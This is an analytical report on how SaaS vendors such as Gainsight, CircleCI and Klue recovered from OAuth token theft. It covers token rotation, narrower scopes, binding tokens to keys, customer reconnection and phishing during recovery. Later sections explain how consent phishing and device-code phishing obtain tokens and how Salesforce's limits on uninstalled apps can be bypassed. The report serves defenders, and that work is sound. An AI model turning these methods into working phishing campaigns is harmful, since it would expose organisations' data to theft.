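Keeping the old application open alongside the new one removes the advantage. While Staircase's old and new Salesforce connectors both worked, Gainsight had two sets of credentials to protect. The overlap spared customers who had just reconnected from having to do it again right away, but the Zendesk connection avoided the overlap by coming back only in its newer version.

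Keeping the same application with a new secret is reasonable if the platform has revoked every old token, because a thief then has no valid token to use with the new secret. If the revocation may have been incomplete, a new application identity is worth the extra work.

### How CircleCI replaced tokens for its customers

CircleCI needed access to its customers' source code, so it held OAuth tokens for GitHub and for Bitbucket, a similar service owned by Atlassian. After the theft, it replaced these tokens for nearly all its customers without asking them to do anything.

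CircleCI replaced the GitHub tokens itself, beginning at 04:00 UTC on 31 December 2022 and finishing on 7 January 2023. The work took a week because GitHub limits how many requests a program may send, even though CircleCI worked with GitHub to raise the limit. Atlassian expired all the Bitbucket tokens in under four hours, and each user received a new one at the next login. Zuber (2023), in *CircleCI security alert*, told customers they needed to do nothing further about either kind of token.

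On 5 January, CircleCI was still telling customers to revoke its entry in their GitHub settings and log in again, and some had done so before it replaced the tokens centrally. A vendor that plans to replace tokens centrally should say so before it sends manual instructions.

A more serious weakness was that CircleCI may have spent four and a half days putting new GitHub tokens into systems that the intruder could still enter. It began replacing the tokens on 31 December because one customer's token had been stolen, but it did not discover until 4 January that the intruder had got in through an engineer's infected laptop. It shut off that engineer's access at 16:35 that day.

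Probably nobody stole the replacement GitHub tokens issued before 5 January, since the last unauthorised activity in CircleCI's records was on 22 December. But CircleCI told customers that only what they entered after 5 January could be considered secure, and it has not reported replacing those early tokens again. CircleCI was still right to start early, because the stolen tokens would otherwise have kept working. Replacing the early tokens a second time would have removed the doubt without requiring anything of customers.

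CircleCI and its partners replaced the tokens they could change, but customers still had to replace their SSH keys, which programs use to log in to servers, and all the passwords and cloud keys they had stored with CircleCI. Zuber reminded them to change each one in the system it gives access to, not just delete it from CircleCI. Amazon Web Services emailed customers lists of their keys that might have leaked. Other platforms could do the same for API keys that customers create by hand, if the vendor gives them a list.

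Customers may also need to reauthenticate when a vendor replaces credentials itself. For example, Gainsight planned to replace the keys for some services, but customers still had to reauthenticate each connection before it would work.

CircleCI's method is convenient, but it renews a vendor's access without asking customers to decide whether to trust the vendor again. It also renews connections that nobody uses anymore, with the same broad permissions as before. CircleCI's customers could at least revoke its access to GitHub themselves. If a vendor's systems are demonstrably clean, I expect most customers would prefer to have no work to do, but a platform that offers this method should tell customers what it has renewed.

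### One consent or 401

Suppose a customer connects a sales tool to Salesforce through one integration user, and 400 of its salespeople also connect their own accounts. The customer has to give one consent if the vendor restores only the integration user's connection, but 401 if the vendor restores them all.

| Event | Integration user only | Integration user and 400 individuals |
|---|---|---|
| First reconnection | 1 | 401 |
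| Total if the vendor then registers a new application | 2 | 802 |
| A year of authorisations that expire every 30 days | 12 | 4,812 |

The difference of 400 is tolerable once, at least for a well-organised company. It becomes a problem if the vendor gets the order wrong and has to ask again, or if the platform makes every authorisation expire.

Using only the integration user means losing some features. Gainsight's tool for tracking renewals could exchange data with Salesforce either through the integration user or as the person logged in. On 15 December 2025, features that connected as the person logged in were working for American customers but not yet for European ones. When employees make changes through their own accounts, Salesforce can also record their names, which helps anyone who later investigates a theft.

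Having each salesperson consent separately does little to limit a theft from the vendor. Each token gives access only to what that salesperson can see, but an intruder who copies the vendor's whole token store gets all 401. A single integration user with carefully limited permissions exposes less. The administrator must be logged in as that user when giving consent, because the token carries the permissions of whoever authorises it. Clicking "Allow" from an ordinary administrator's account may give the vendor access to almost everything.

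### Making the new grant safer than the old one

Customers have to authorise the integration again anyway, so this is the easiest time to restrict what they authorise. The table compares the main measures. Its last column covers the case of an intruder who runs code inside the vendor's own service, as happened at Klue.

| Measure | What it stops | Would it help against code inside the service? |
|---|---|---|
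| Fewer scopes | Access to data the integration does not need | Yes, because every stolen token opens less |
| Shorter-lived access tokens | Use of a stolen access token after it expires | Very little, because the code can collect the next one |
| Refresh token rotation | Use of an old copy of a refresh token | Very little while the code is running |
| Expiry of unused refresh tokens | Use of tokens from abandoned connections | Only for abandoned connections |
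| Address restrictions | Requests from the thief's own computers | Partly, because the thief must work through the vendor's servers |
| Tokens bound to a key | Use of a token without the vendor's private key | Partly, if the code cannot copy the key |

Reducing the scopes is the only measure here that clearly helps no matter what the intruder does. The IETF advises platforms to restrict each access token to the minimum resources and actions an application needs. The vendor should settle its list of scopes before customers authorise the application, because a refresh token carries the scopes the customer approved. If the vendor shortens the list later, existing grants may keep the broader scopes.

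If a platform's scopes are very broad, the customer can still restrict access by limiting the integration user's permissions. The Klue thieves took support case data as well as business contacts. A customer whose integration user couldn't read support cases would have lost less, and a tool for studying competitors can probably do most of its work without that data.

Vendors seem less keen on narrowing scopes than on the other measures. *Connected App Security Enhancements* (Brown, 2026) lists four new protections for Gainsight's Salesforce connection: shorter lives for refresh tokens, rotation, address restrictions and PKCE. It does not list fewer scopes. PKCE protects the authorisation code by requiring the program that finishes an authorisation to prove that it also started it. PKCE is worth having, and the IETF recommends it, but it does not protect tokens already in the vendor's store.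 CircleCI did plan to narrow its permissions, by moving to a newer kind of GitHub application that allows finer control.

### How rotation detects a thief

Rotation makes a stolen refresh token useless as soon as the vendor uses the original, which a nightly job would do within a day.

If the thief uses the copy first, the platform gives the thief the replacement. The vendor's nightly job then presents the original, which the platform has already cancelled, and this reveals that two parties hold the same token. The platform can't tell which is the thief, so it revokes the active token. The theft stops, and the customer has to authorise the integration again.

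A vendor rebuilding its systems can trigger this alarm by accident. If engineers restore the token store from last week's backup, the service will present refresh tokens that the platform has already cancelled. This looks the same as theft to the platform, which may disconnect every customer whose token was in the backup. Engineers should therefore finish restoring databases before customers authorise the integration, and they need a different plan for recovering from any later failure.

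Rotation would not have stopped Klue's intruder, whose code collected access tokens as well as refresh tokens. A thief can use a stolen access token without requesting a new one, so that use would not have set off the alarm. The code could also have collected the service's next tokens when they arrived.

### Gainsight's 30-day limit

The 30-day limit on Gainsight's Salesforce connections raises the question of whether rotation is enough without a fixed expiry date. When a connection expired, scheduled jobs paused until someone authorised it again, but no data was lost. Gainsight first reported the limit on 12 January 2026, and Salesforce removed it two weeks later. Krempges explained that rotation had made it unnecessary.

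It is not entirely clear whose setting caused the problem. On 9 January, three days before Gainsight called the limit unexpected, Brown announced that Gainsight was itself enforcing shorter lifetimes for its Salesforce app's refresh tokens. He did not say how long the tokens would last. The two measures may have been unrelated, or the companies may have been describing the same setting.

Gainsight was right about connections in daily use. If the connector runs every night, rotation makes a stolen token useless within about a day. Under the 30-day limit alone, a token stolen at a random moment would work for another 15 days on average. The limit would therefore have added little protection, and customers would have had to consent to each connection about twelve times a year.

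Rotation does not protect abandoned connections, because it cancels an old token only when somebody uses it. If a customer stops using the product and nobody revokes the token, the vendor never presents it again, and a thief who also has the client secret can use it years later without triggering an alert. Gainsight had particular reason to worry about this, since its case involved tokens that were years old. Rotation would have cancelled any that Gainsight used again after the thief copied them, but not those whose connections had already been abandoned.

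A 30-day limit would have ended all of them, but so would the IETF's less strict recommendation that a refresh token expire if the application has not used it for some time. Active customers would not have to consent again under this rule. A thief could keep a stolen token valid by using it regularly, so a platform might add a fixed limit of perhaps a year. For the customer with 401 connections, that would mean 401 consents a year instead of the 4,812 needed under a 30-day limit.

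In its 26 January announcement, Gainsight promised only that "actively used connections" would continue without interruption. Salesforce may therefore have kept a rule that idle connections expire. That would be the best outcome of the dispute, but neither company has confirmed that such a rule exists.

### Restricting where a token works

An IP address restriction makes the platform refuse requests that do not come from the vendor's servers. It would have been very effective in the Gainsight case, where the intruder's requests came from elsewhere. Drift's traffic came from a published set of addresses, and Salesloft told its partners to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. A platform that enforced that list could have refused those connections.

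Brown's description of the restriction covers the exchange and renewal of tokens but does not mention ordinary requests for data. If the restriction does not cover those requests, a thief with a stolen access token could still use it from anywhere until it expired. A customer can close this gap in Salesforce by setting the permitted addresses in the integration user's profile, as Gainsight advised in November 2025. Salesforce enforces a restriction set there even if the connected app's settings are looser.

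### Binding a token to a key

An ordinary access token works for anyone who has it. A platform can instead bind the token to a private key held by the vendor, so that a copied token won't work without the key. There are two established ways to do this.

The first is DPoP, which Fett and colleagues specified. The vendor's program creates a pair of keys and includes a signed proof when it asks for a token. The platform links the new access token to the public key. For every later request, the program signs a new proof covering the request's type, its destination address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the access token. The platform refuses the request if the signature does not match the key linked to that token.

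The second is mutual TLS. TLS encrypts ordinary web connections, and normally only the website presents a certificate to prove its identity. With mutual TLS, the vendor's server presents one too. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes how the same certificate can identify the application and bind its tokens.

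DPoP leaves a gap for vendors like Klue because it binds refresh tokens only for applications without client credentials, such as programs running on a user's phone. For a vendor's server, Fett and colleagues rely on the existing rule that the application must prove its identity before it can use a refresh token. A thief with both the refresh token and the client secret could therefore request a new access token and bind it to their own key. Vendors should combine DPoP with a private key that proves the application's identity, kept where an intruder can't copy it.

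The vendor can't introduce either method by itself, because the platform has to check the tokens. Fett and colleagues warn that a service that doesn't support DPoP would most likely accept a bound token as an ordinary one. Customers would then see a protection listed that did nothing to stop a thief.

Even a complete system gives limited protection when an intruder runs code inside the vendor's service. The IETF acknowledges that binding a token to a key fails if an attacker gets both, and gives corrupted client software as an example. The intruder at CircleCI took encryption keys from a running process and could have taken a signing key the same way. If the signing key is in a security module, the intruder's code can still request signatures, but only while that code is running.

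The code might also sign proofs for future use and send them out with the token. Each proof works with only one access token, so it becomes useless when that token expires. A platform can block these proofs sooner by requiring every proof to include a recent, unpredictable value from the platform.

How much any of this would have helped at Klue depends partly on where the requests to Salesforce came from. According to FINRA's *Klue OAuth Breach and Salesforce Data Exfiltration* (2026), the thieves used the stolen tokens to enter customers' Salesforce environments directly. Klue says Salesforce's warning concerned activity that came from Klue's own integration service. Klue may have meant only that the requests carried its application's identity, in which case the two accounts agree.

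If the thieves connected directly, an address restriction or a well-protected key would have blocked those requests. They could then have changed the planted code to send the same queries from Klue's servers, but this would have taken more work and left more traces with Klue. It would also have stopped working on the morning of 12 June, when Klue disabled the affected containers, whereas a copied token can work from anywhere until it expires or someone revokes it. Neither the address restriction nor the key would have protected records that the code could reach before that morning.

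## Getting customers to authorise the integration again

From 10 December 2025, Gainsight's customers could authorise their Salesforce connection again. Gainsight expected this to take 10 to 45 minutes for several of its products. Finding the right people and the right package could take much longer. Customers that connected Gainsight to other services also had to repeat parts of the work for each one.

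Customers of the main product first checked a Gainsight settings page to see whether their data was in an American or a European data centre. A Salesforce administrator then had to install Gainsight's package for that region. Finally, the person whose Salesforce account had authorised the old connection opened Gainsight's list of connectors and authorised the new one.

The table shows what Gainsight asked of a customer that used all the affected features, based mainly on the updates by Krempges.

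| Date | Request | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 November 2025 | Replace Google login with SAML | IT administrator and Gainsight administrator, on a call together |
| From 1 December | Authorise Google Calendar again | Each employee who used it |
| By 4 December | Replace Amazon S3 keys from before 2025 | Whoever managed the storage |
| From 10 December | Install the data package and authorise Salesforce | Salesforce administrator and the original authorising user |
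| 18–25 December | Authorise HubSpot, Gong and Zendesk as each returned | Gainsight administrator |
| From 9 January 2026 | Authorise Salesforce again after 30 days | The authorising user |
| By 13 February | Replace keys for other services; replace the old package for Gainsight's screens | Owners of those services; Salesforce administrator |
| From 17 February | Reauthenticate services whose keys Gainsight planned to replace | Gainsight administrator |

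That is about eleven requests in twelve weeks, counting HubSpot, Gong and Zendesk separately. Few customers probably used everything on the list, but even one that used only Salesforce and Gong had several dates to remember.

### Where the work stalls

The person who needs the connection usually can't restore it alone. A Gainsight administrator sees the failed reports, but only a Salesforce administrator can install the package. *CE+Salesforce Integration Reconnection Guide* (Brown, 2026) lists three participants for reconnecting Northpass, Gainsight's customer-training product: an administrator for each system and the integration user, whose password someone has to obtain. The guide suggests a short joint session if the Salesforce administrator isn't available at the start.

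The original authorising user may also have left the company. In *Salesforce integration user deactivation* (Ninitza, 2024), a Salesforce customer froze a colleague's account and found that the connector to Jira, a work-tracking tool, had stopped. In a similar post, *Salesforce Integration Failing*, jdoan describes a Zoom package whose installer had left, where nobody could change the user its scheduled job ran as. Neither company was recovering from a theft, but a mass revocation exposes every such case at once. Gainsight's *Staircase Integration Reconnection Guide* recommends connecting through an integration user instead of an employee's login, which avoids the problem next time.

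A new package may also have to pass the customer's security review. The extra permission let customers reconnect without the package. This helped those with slow reviewers, but it also let an impatient department restore the data connection before the security team had finished its review.

The package names were easy to confuse. By 7 January, Gainsight's list of approved packages had eight entries across five products. For the main product, "Gainsight CS Connected App" transferred data, while "Gainsight Customer Success" only displayed Gainsight's screens inside Salesforce. A customer who installed only the second would see Gainsight working again and might reasonably assume that data was being transferred. Some customers also had to replace an older package called "Gainsight CSM". Krempges acknowledged that many customers found the packages confusing.

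Customers of PX, Gainsight's usage-tracking product, had to install a package that the old connection had not needed. One asked on 5 January whether the requirement was new, because he didn't remember it from the original setup. *Gainsight PX Salesforce Integration Restoration Guide* (Brown, 2025) also warns that an administrator logged in to several Salesforce environments may connect the wrong one, and recommends using a private browser window.

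Gainsight published that guide on 8 December, more than two weeks before PX customers could use it. An early guide gives customers time to find their administrators, but some will try the steps immediately. On 11 December, according to Pingoru's copy of the PX status page, Gainsight advised PX customers not to try them yet.

### Support and notices

Ganapathi offered customers restoration specialists, live and recorded office hours, and step-by-step guides. Gainsight also ran restoration courses. A week before the reconnection, Gainsight briefed executives separately and held a session for administrators solely on restoring their systems. This let administrators ask about packages without sitting through questions on the investigation.

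Customers moving from Google login to SAML had to propose two or three time slots for a call that both of their administrators could attend. Gainsight warned that it might need to ask for more slots because of the high number of requests.

The written updates were easier to miss. Gainsight kept adding to one long forum post, and subscribers received no alerts when it was edited. A customer wrote on the forum that an administrator could reconnect two products, see them working and move on. When the 30-day limit disconnected them weeks later, the administrator would open a support ticket about a problem Gainsight had already explained. A Gainsight employee replied that each update also appeared on the main status page, but the customer used a different product and had not known to look there.

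At another administrator's company, the Salesforce team had scheduled a renewal every four weeks to deal with the same limit, but then learned that nobody could renew a connection before it expired. Renewal also involved security steps that the Gainsight administrators could not perform alone, so the administrator expected an outage every month until Salesforce removed the limit.

Gainsight used a better method for replacing keys to other services. It wrote directly to each affected customer with a list of that customer's own connectors, so customers could act without working out which parts of a general announcement applied to them.

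### What a deadline achieves and what it breaks

After 4 December 2025, Gainsight no longer connected to customers' S3 storage with keys from before 2025, whether or not the customers had read its notices. The main advantage of a hard deadline is that it applies even to customers who have put off acting, and it ends connections that everyone has forgotten.

Gainsight gave at most about a day's public notice of that cut-off, although it had been advising customers to replace the keys since late November. Krempges's post is timestamped 25 hours before the cut-off began, and Pingoru's copy of the status page shows the news appearing less than 13 hours before.

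Customers had much longer to replace their keys for BigQuery, ServiceNow and other services. The first deadline was 19 January 2026, a public holiday in the United States. Gainsight extended it to 13 February, after which it would disable any old key until the customer replaced it. Krempges's public notice of the extension is dated 20 January, the day after the first deadline. Krempges marked the December cut-off as completed but not the February one, so it is unclear how strictly Gainsight enforced it.

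The extension was reasonable. If the keys had leaked in 2023, another 25 days added little to the time a thief had already had, and the extension spared some customers an outage. But customers who had hurried to meet the first date learned that Gainsight might extend its deadlines, which makes the next deadline less effective.

A deadline also stops every report and scheduled job that still depends on the old key. The new date was the Friday before another American holiday weekend, so some customers might not have noticed a broken connection until Tuesday. If a vendor sets the deadline for a Tuesday or Wednesday morning, both the vendor and its customers will have staff at work to deal with the failures.

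A more serious limitation is that disabling a key inside Gainsight does not stop a thief from using a copy, which works until the customer cancels the key at its source. Krempges told customers to generate a new key and enter it in Gainsight but did not mention cancelling the old one, though the linked documentation may have covered this. A customer who ignored the deadline could therefore lose the connection and still be exposed. Vendors should ask customers to confirm both that they have a new key and that the old one no longer works.

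### What happened when British bank customers had to reconnect

No return rate for Gainsight, Salesloft or Klue customers appears to be public. The nearest large case with figures is open banking in Britain, which lets people share bank account data with budgeting apps, lenders and accounting software. Customers used to have to log in again at their bank every 90 days, with two forms of identification, or the app lost access. They had to do this for every bank and every app.

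In November 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, removed the repeated bank login. Apps must now ask customers every 90 days whether they still consent, which Finextra's *FCA's amendment to the 90 day PSD2 rule comes into effect* describes as a choice between "yes" and "no". The British lender Zopa still tells customers in *How often will I have to provide consent to open banking data* that it will stop showing their account details if they don't confirm.

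According to Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3 month re-authentication requirement*, the FCA cited one trade association's report that apps were losing 20–40% of customers at the 90-day mark. The association was probably FDATA, which lobbies for financial technology companies. FDATA's *Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper*, written for the European banking regulator, gives the same range. FDATA's European head wrote in The Paypers' *The detrimental impact of SCA and 90 day reauthentication* that the group had shared its evidence with British authorities.

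These figures need some caution because FDATA's members wanted the rule abolished. The group also reported losses of between 13% and 65%, depending on the type of business. At one company, quarterly losses rose from just under 7% to 44% after open banking began. That rise can't be attributed to the 90-day rule alone, because the way apps connected to banks had also changed and FDATA blamed some of the losses on faulty bank systems. *Explaining changes to the 90 day rule for open banking access*, by TrueLayer, which sells these connections, mentions average losses above 50% at many businesses.

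The FCA did not use any of these figures to predict what its change would achieve. Its *Regulator Assessment* (2021) puts no monetary value on the benefits because the FCA knew of no data from which to estimate how far customer losses would fall. It estimates that companies would spend about £3.3 million on systems and project work to make the change. Most of the 90 responses supported the proposal, and three opposed removing the 90-day login.

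FDATA's most useful figures come from a single app and show when people returned. Of every 100 users, roughly 27 logged in at their bank again on time, 40 did so late, and 33 did not and stopped using the service at day 90. More than half of those 33 later opened the app again, which suggests that they still wanted it. A vendor that counts returns only on the first day would badly underestimate how many customers intend to come back.

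### How business administrators differ

I expect a smaller share of business customers than of consumers to abandon a disconnected integration. A consumer who loses a budgeting app may forget about it, but a company has paid for Gainsight, its staff complain when their reports are empty, and restoring the connection is part of somebody's job. Businesses may take longer to reconnect, though, because, unlike a consumer, an employee may need someone else's permission.

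Business customers also have a reason to hesitate that the bank customers lacked. Gainsight's customers had to decide whether to trust a vendor again after a theft, whereas the 90-day rule interrupted connections that nobody had attacked. Some of the Gainsight customers who didn't return may have deliberately chosen not to.

Small companies that use outside bookkeepers are a closer match. The bookkeeper needs the bank data, but the client has to log in, just as a Gainsight administrator depends on a Salesforce administrator. FDATA described a cloud accounting company's 2020 survey of nearly 500 bookkeepers and accountants. Of those surveyed, 97.3% spent time chasing clients to renew access, and 69% spent at least an extra hour per client each month helping them reconnect. The accounting company had an interest in the result, but the pattern is plausible.

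Some clients suggested adding their accountants as users of their bank accounts so the accountants could renew the connections themselves. Similarly, a software customer's Salesforce administrator might give a colleague the integration user's password to avoid another meeting. This would restore the connection sooner but weaken control of the account the customer is trying to protect. A vendor can make this less tempting by offering a call with both administrators.

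### Whether repeated requests reduce attention

The open banking figures don't show whether the people who came back read what they were approving. The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2021), which advises the FCA on consumers' interests, warned that people might tick a box without understanding the consequences. It also argued that some inconvenience is desirable because it helps ensure that people have properly consented.

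People did not seem to learn much about the process from repeating it. In the survey, 83% of bookkeepers said their clients were unfamiliar with it. The survey recorded the bookkeepers' impressions and did not test the clients, but it gives little support to the idea that people become more careful with practice.

During Gainsight's recovery, administrators could easily stop paying close attention. An administrator might click through several similar approval screens in December and another in January. Until 12 December, customers installing the new data package also had to continue past a Salesforce warning, as Gainsight advised. The advice was sound because the package was genuine, but it gave administrators practice in ignoring Salesforce warnings.

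A vendor can publish the exact permissions that the approval screen should show, so that the administrator can check the screen against the list. A difference may reveal a forged request. The vendor should also combine requests where it can, such as by asking for new keys during the same call in which the customer reconnects Salesforce.

The Consumer Panel would have kept the bank login but required it less often, perhaps every six or twelve months, with reminders in between. This seems a better model for business connections than frequent confirmations, because an administrator can prepare properly for an annual review but is likely to click through monthly ones without checking them.

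### Opening to everyone or in waves

The FCA estimates the cost of new rules by multiplying minutes of staff time by the cost per minute and the number of companies. A vendor can plan its support with a similar calculation:

days needed = customers needing help × minutes each ÷ (60 × staff × hours each can spend helping per day)

Suppose a vendor has 1,600 customers, and half of them need 45 minutes of help each. The 45 minutes is Brown's estimate for reconnecting Northpass and filling in missing data, and the other inputs are invented. The vendor needs 600 hours of staff time. If 20 specialists can each spend six hours a day on calls, the work takes five days.

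The time needed to finish depends heavily on the length of each call. Brown (2025), in *Skilljar + Salesforce Reconnection Guide*, estimates 10–15 minutes, while a Staircase customer who also reviews the configuration may need two hours. The same staff would finish in under two days at 15 minutes per customer, but would need more than thirteen days at two hours.

The next table compares three ways of opening the connection, assuming that every customer is ready when invited and that those who need no help reconnect the same day. For the last column, we also assume that the vendor discovers a fault on the first evening and that everyone who has already reconnected must do so again.

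| Plan | Average day of return | Last customer returns | Customers who must repeat the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on day 1 | 2 | Day 5 | 960 |
| Five equal daily waves | 3 | Day 5 | 320 |
| 40 customers on day 1, everyone else on day 2 | 2.9 | Day 6 | 40 |

The advantage of inviting customers to reconnect in waves is that fewer of them suffer from an early mistake. Waves do not get the last customer back any sooner, because customers need the same amount of help. Customers wait for an invitation instead of for support, and the 800 who could have reconnected unaided are delayed. The small first group alone provides most of the protection and delays the last customer by one day. SIFMA's framework also starts a reconnection with a small group.

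A one-day trial would not have caught Gainsight's later problems. On 18 December, eight days after the main product returned, a configuration fault caused some customers' Salesforce jobs to fail. The 30-day limit could not have been noticed until January. To find a problem like the 30-day limit in a trial, a vendor would have to keep most customers waiting for a month, which would be hard to justify.

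Customers are also unlikely to return all at once, because they have to find administrators and complete reviews. Many of FDATA's bank customers returned late even without those obstacles. If I had to choose a plan from these figures, I would start with a small group, open to everyone the next day, and have customers book appointments for individual help. The vendor could reserve the earliest appointments for customers with urgent work and no substitute for the integration.

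### Customers who never return

A British government department thought the 90-day rule appeared "to cause attrition even among engaged consumers", according to Curinos' *FCA to overturn 90-day Open Banking quagmire*. FDATA complained that some returning users had to set up their service from scratch. A business customer that misses its notices may also keep paying for a product that no longer receives its data.

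The Consumer Panel saw lapses as protection for people who had stopped using an app, and argued that providers should not keep reading inactive customers' data. The Gainsight case supports this view, since regular expiry would have removed any of the years-old stolen tokens no longer in use.

Each argument is right about some customers, and a vendor can often tell which. If a customer's connection ran every night until the platform revoked it, silence probably means that the message went to the wrong person or an administrator is busy, so the vendor should telephone. If the connection had been idle for a year, one clear notice is enough, and the vendor should let the connection lapse.

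Automatic lapses also work best when the platform enforces them. Under the FCA's current rule, the app asks the customer for consent and must stop reading the data if the customer doesn't give it. That is sensible for an honest app, but a thief with a working token can ignore the customer's answer. A platform can make the token expire for everyone who holds it, including the thief.

If a customer doesn't reconnect, the old package may still be in its Salesforce environment, the integration user may still be able to log in, and keys that staff pasted into Gainsight may still open other services. A customer that has decided to leave should uninstall the package, disable the integration user if nothing else relies on it, cancel the keys and ask the vendor to delete its data. The vendor should send these instructions with its final reminder, since a customer that has stopped using the product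 is unlikely to look for them.

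## Phishing and false authorisation requests during recovery

After a mass revocation, customers waiting to reconnect an integration expect an urgent message asking them to follow a link and approve access, which is also what a phishing message would ask. Administrators would normally be suspicious of such a request, but they may be less so when they are expecting one and colleagues whose reports are empty want a quick answer.

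### What the thieves may already know

The stolen records can help an impostor sound genuine. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Huntress warned its customers that the Klue thieves might have their business contact details, records of the products they had tried or bought, and sales correspondence. Jamf, a software company that also used Klue, warned of people posing as Jamf employees. ThaiCERT's *LastPass Confirms Customer CRM Data Exposure Following Supply Chain Attack* reports that the password manager LastPass lost names, phone numbers, support case information and sales records.

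Those warnings went to the customers of Klue's customers, but a forged request to reconnect Klue would go to the staff who manage Klue and Salesforce at companies such as Jamf. The thieves may have had some of these employees' details too. Gong's *Klue Security Incident* (2026) reports that the intruder may have read the names, job titles and email addresses of Gong users at some companies that had connected Klue. Job titles would help a caller decide whom to ring. Gong advised everyone using the Klue integration to watch for phishing emails and unexpected calls. After the Drift thefts, the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* similarly suggested warning employees who deal with vendors.

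Contact details remain useful to thieves for years. In August 2026 Trezor, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, learned that thieves had stolen customer records from its shipping company. Help Net Security's *Trezor customers hit with phishing calls and letters after shipping-partner breach* (2026) reports that the records covered about 67,000 Americans who had ordered between 2019 and 2021. Several customers reported phishing calls and letters with QR codes that led to fake websites.

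### Whether anyone has forged a reconnection request

Nobody appears to have documented a forged reconnection request in the Drift, Gainsight or Klue cases. The hostile emails that followed the Klue theft were extortion demands. FINRA reports that the sender used the alias "mr bean" and lists sending domains with names such as "robinskitchen", so the sender made little attempt to imitate Klue. Forged requests may still have gone unreported, because people who recognise a forgery often just delete it, and a company that fell for one has little reason to announce it.

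The closest documented case involved CoinTracking, which helps people calculate cryptocurrency tax and connects to their exchange accounts by API key. On 9 September 2026, a forged email warned some of its users of a data breach and urged them to "refresh API Keys" quickly. Schilli (2026), in *Security Notice*, explained that CoinTracking's systems had not been compromised. An attacker had entered customer accounts at Brevo, a company that sends email for other businesses, and sent the message from Brevo's real servers.

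The usual authentication checks test whether a server has permission to send mail for a domain. Brevo had that permission, so the forged email passed. The attacker breached 138 Brevo accounts, exported contacts from 43 and sent phishing emails from six, according to The Record's *Multiple crypto companies warn customers of phishing emails after alleged provider breach*.

The attacker had to invent a breach to deceive CoinTracking's users, but someone writing to Gainsight's customers in December 2025 could have cited a real one. PhishFort, which sells phishing protection, claims that dozens of fake "revoke" and "migrate" websites appear within hours of a publicised cryptocurrency theft. Its claim is about a different industry, but the method would transfer easily to business software.

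### How a customer can approve the wrong application

In consent phishing, an attacker registers an application on a genuine platform and sends people a link to its consent screen. Anyone who clicks "Allow" gives the attacker a token. A second login factor doesn't prevent this, because the web address is correct and the user logs in normally. Salesforce disabled the compromised vendor Klue's app, but that block wouldn't cover an attacker's app with a similar name, because it would have its own identity on the platform.

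Device-code phishing abuses a version of OAuth for televisions and other devices that are awkward to type on. The device shows a short code, its owner enters the code on a computer, and the device receives a token. An attacker starts this process on their own machine and persuades someone else to enter the code. Passkeys don't prevent this, because they protect against false login pages and the victim is on the genuine site, often already logged in (The Hacker News, *6 Reasons Why Device Code Phishing is the Fastest-Growing Threat of 2026*, 2026).

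These codes usually expire after 15 minutes, which used to limit the attack. In April 2026 Microsoft described a campaign that created a new code only when the victim opened the attacker's page, according to Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover* (2026). The victim could therefore open the email hours late and still see a working code.

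In a 2025 telephone campaign, callers posing as IT support guided employees to Salesforce's page for connecting apps and had them enter a code, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025). The code connected the attacker's copy of Data Loader, Salesforce's tool for moving records in bulk. Some callers named their copy "My Ticket Portal" to match their story about a support ticket. During a recovery, a caller could just as easily name it after the disconnected vendor. Google was among the victims and lost basic business information such as company names and contact details.

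### How common these attacks have become

Researchers agree that device-code phishing grew quickly in 2026, but they count different things. Barracuda, an email security company, counted 7 million attacks in four weeks. IT Brew's *What is device token phishing?* reports that Huntress counted 344 targeted organisations in the two weeks from 2 March. ITWeb's *OAuth token theft surges as attackers weaponise consent* quotes a figure from Mimecast, another email security company, of more than 50,000 campaigns between March and May.

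Microsoft, by contrast, considered device-code phishing an early trend in the first quarter, not yet on the scale of older kinds of phishing. It counted about 10.7 million email attacks that quarter in which criminals impersonated a business contact. Barracuda's figure implies a higher rate for device-code attacks alone, so the two companies probably define an attack differently. By April, Microsoft was reporting 10 to 15 new device-code campaigns a day.

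In November 2026 a single operation got into 326 Microsoft accounts at 305 organisations and registered 468 of its own devices to them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026), which summarises research by Huntress.

These figures mostly concern Microsoft accounts, and none shows how many attackers pretended to be restoring an integration. Security work is a common pretext, though. Microsoft (2026) reports that attackers have used a supposed move to passkeys to get into cloud accounts since May 2026.

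### Salesforce's limits on uninstalled apps

In September 2025, Salesforce responded to the telephone campaign by stopping most users from authorising "uninstalled" apps, which are apps that no administrator has installed. People who had already authorised such an app are exempt unless it connects by device code (Salesforce, *Get Ready*, 2025). According to Martin and Chittum's *Salesforce Hardens Connected Apps Security Amid Social Engineering Attacks* (2025), Salesforce blocked device codes for all uninstalled apps because an attacker needs only an app's public identifier to start the device-code process.

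Two permissions let a user bypass the limits. One is "Approve Uninstalled Connected Apps", which Gainsight suggested to some customers. The other, "Use Any API Client", also covers apps the organisation has blocked. Salesforce recommends giving these permissions only to people who manage or test apps, such as administrators and developers.

Salesforce's limits on who can approve apps should stop a fraudulent caller who reaches an ordinary salesperson. They do much less when the caller reaches an administrator because, according to Cirrus Insight, Salesforce automatically gives the approval permission to its standard System Administrator profile. Martin and Chittum warned that if an attacker persuades an administrator to authorise an app, the risk is the same as before. Administrators also expect reconnection requests during recovery.

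### Gainsight's two ways around the limits

The exemption for existing connections apparently no longer applied after the mass revocation. Krempges told customers in December 2025 that the user who had authorised Gainsight's old connection might now get an error message. Gainsight offered customers two solutions, each of which encouraged a risky habit.

The recommended solution was to install Gainsight's new package from a link. Until 12 December, Salesforce showed a warning during installation, and customers had to tick a box confirming they understood that the package was not authorised before they could continue. Salesforce's *Install Notifications for Unauthorized Managed Packages* explains that the same warning appears whether a package is waiting for its security review or has failed it, so customers could not tell from the screen which applied to Gainsight's package.

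Salesforce had already approved the connection and customers had been without it for 20 days, so Gainsight had a practical reason to post the instructions before the package passed its review. The package passed about 45 hours later, according to the times on Gainsight's status page. Until then, customers couldn't find it in Salesforce's marketplace and had to trust a link. Installation links for any company's package can lead to Salesforce's own website, so a correct address did not show who had made the package. Most customers could probably have waited two more days, and Gainsight could have reserved the link for those with urgent work. Its later instructions for a related package include a route through the marketplace, where the customer selects the package Gainsight published.

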